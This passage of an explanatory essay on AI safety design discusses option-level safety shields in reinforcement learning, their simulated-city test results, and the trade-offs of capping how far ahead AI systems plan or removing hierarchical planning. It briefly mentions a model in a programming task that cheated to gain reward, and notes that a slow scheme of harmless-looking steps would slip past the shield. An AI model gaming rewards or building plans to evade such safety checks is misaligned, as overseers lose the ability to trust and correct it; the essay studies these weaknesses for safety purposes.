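The shield multiplies the agent's probability of choosing each option by P(s, o) and rescales the results to sum to 1. If the agent was equally likely to choose two options with P(s, o) values of 0.9 and 0.1, it now chooses them 90% and 10% of the time. A network learns P(s, o) step by step from experience, much as an agent learns a value function, without a world model. The proof that this calculation has exactly one answer assumes that every option has a maximum duration, so a cap on running time, which designers can enforce with a timeout, also helps the shield.

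Ascari and colleagues tested the method in a simulated city, with four options that each take the agent to the next crossroads in one direction. On the larger map, the agent had to take a long detour to avoid a military zone and, during school hours, pedestrians. When the safety network was trained in advance, the agent learned the route with almost no violations. When the network learned during the task, violations were 83% lower than with the better of the two other methods that consistently reached the goal.

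On a smaller map, the agent had to repeat its last move 30% of the time, so it could skid into pedestrians if it turned too late. There the option shield caused 98% fewer violations than a shield on single actions when trained in advance, and 75% fewer when trained during the task. However, the researchers supplied the options, assumed the rules were correct and gave the agent perfect sensors.

The shield addresses a different danger from the one behind horizon caps. It works when an individual step breaks a rule, such as moving into an occupied cell, so a slow scheme made of harmless-looking steps would pass with a high score. The safety calculation also stops when the option ends, so the shield can approve an option that ends safely in a place with no safe way out. And because the shield rescales the probabilities, an agent whose options are all equally dangerous will choose as it would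 without a shield. For such cases, a designer could add a minimum safety level and a safe way to stop.

### What developers would give up

Removing the upper levels would greatly reduce performance. Without them, HWM's success rate at moving a cup with a robot arm falls from 70% to zero, and H-JEPA's success rate in the ant maze falls from 73% to 18%. Capping how far ahead a system plans would currently sacrifice much less. In the ant maze, the three-level planner had a slightly shorter horizon than the flat one, so a cap of 100 time steps would have left its advantage intact. A cap of one hour would not affect any of the published robot planners, which plan only seconds ahead. A rule against hierarchy would therefore sacrifice most of the benefit without targeting the long horizons that cause concern.

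A cap on reach would become a greater drawback as systems take on longer work. With a limit of one day, a month-long project needs about thirty plans, and someone has to make sure that together they achieve the project's goal. A person can do this by supplying subgoals, as researchers did for the robot arm's flat planner. But the person then has to understand the project well enough to divide it up, and the system cannot use strategies that no person would think of. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of "Move 37", a move by the Go program AlphaGo that baffled leading players in a match it won. A system trained with MONA would probably not have learned the move, because no overseer would have approved it. Farquhar and colleagues consider MONA most useful where outcomes are hard to measure and unfamiliar strategies could be dangerous, and in 2025 they did not recommend it for the systems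 of the time.

Developers may also find it hard to see the benefit of a cap. A company that chose between the two models in the programming task by measured reward would have picked the one that cheated. A commenter on Barak and Edelman's essay pointed out that judging work by its results is useful in practice. It becomes more useful as systems outgrow their overseers' ability to judge each decision. This pushes companies to rely on outcomes rather than approval at the point when approval would matter most.

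Another commenter thought competition might also lead almost everyone to adopt far-sighted systems, even if their advantage were mild, comparable to having 50% more computing power. Checking plans costs money too, and Vendrov expects the cost to rise steeply with the reliability required. A rule of thumb from computer engineering is that each additional nine of reliability, such as going from 99% to 99.9%, multiplies the cost by ten.

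The strength of the pressure depends partly on who suffers when a system misbehaves. Edelman compared using the system to hiring a dishonest employee, which hurts the employer, so companies have a reason to be careful. An opponent in the discussion compared it to burning fossil fuels, where most of the damage falls on other people, and expected companies to train away the visible symptoms and carry on. Many companies would accept a costly cap in their own interest if Edelman is right. If the opponent is right, a company that adopts a cap alone loses business to those that don't, so the cap would have to bind all of them.
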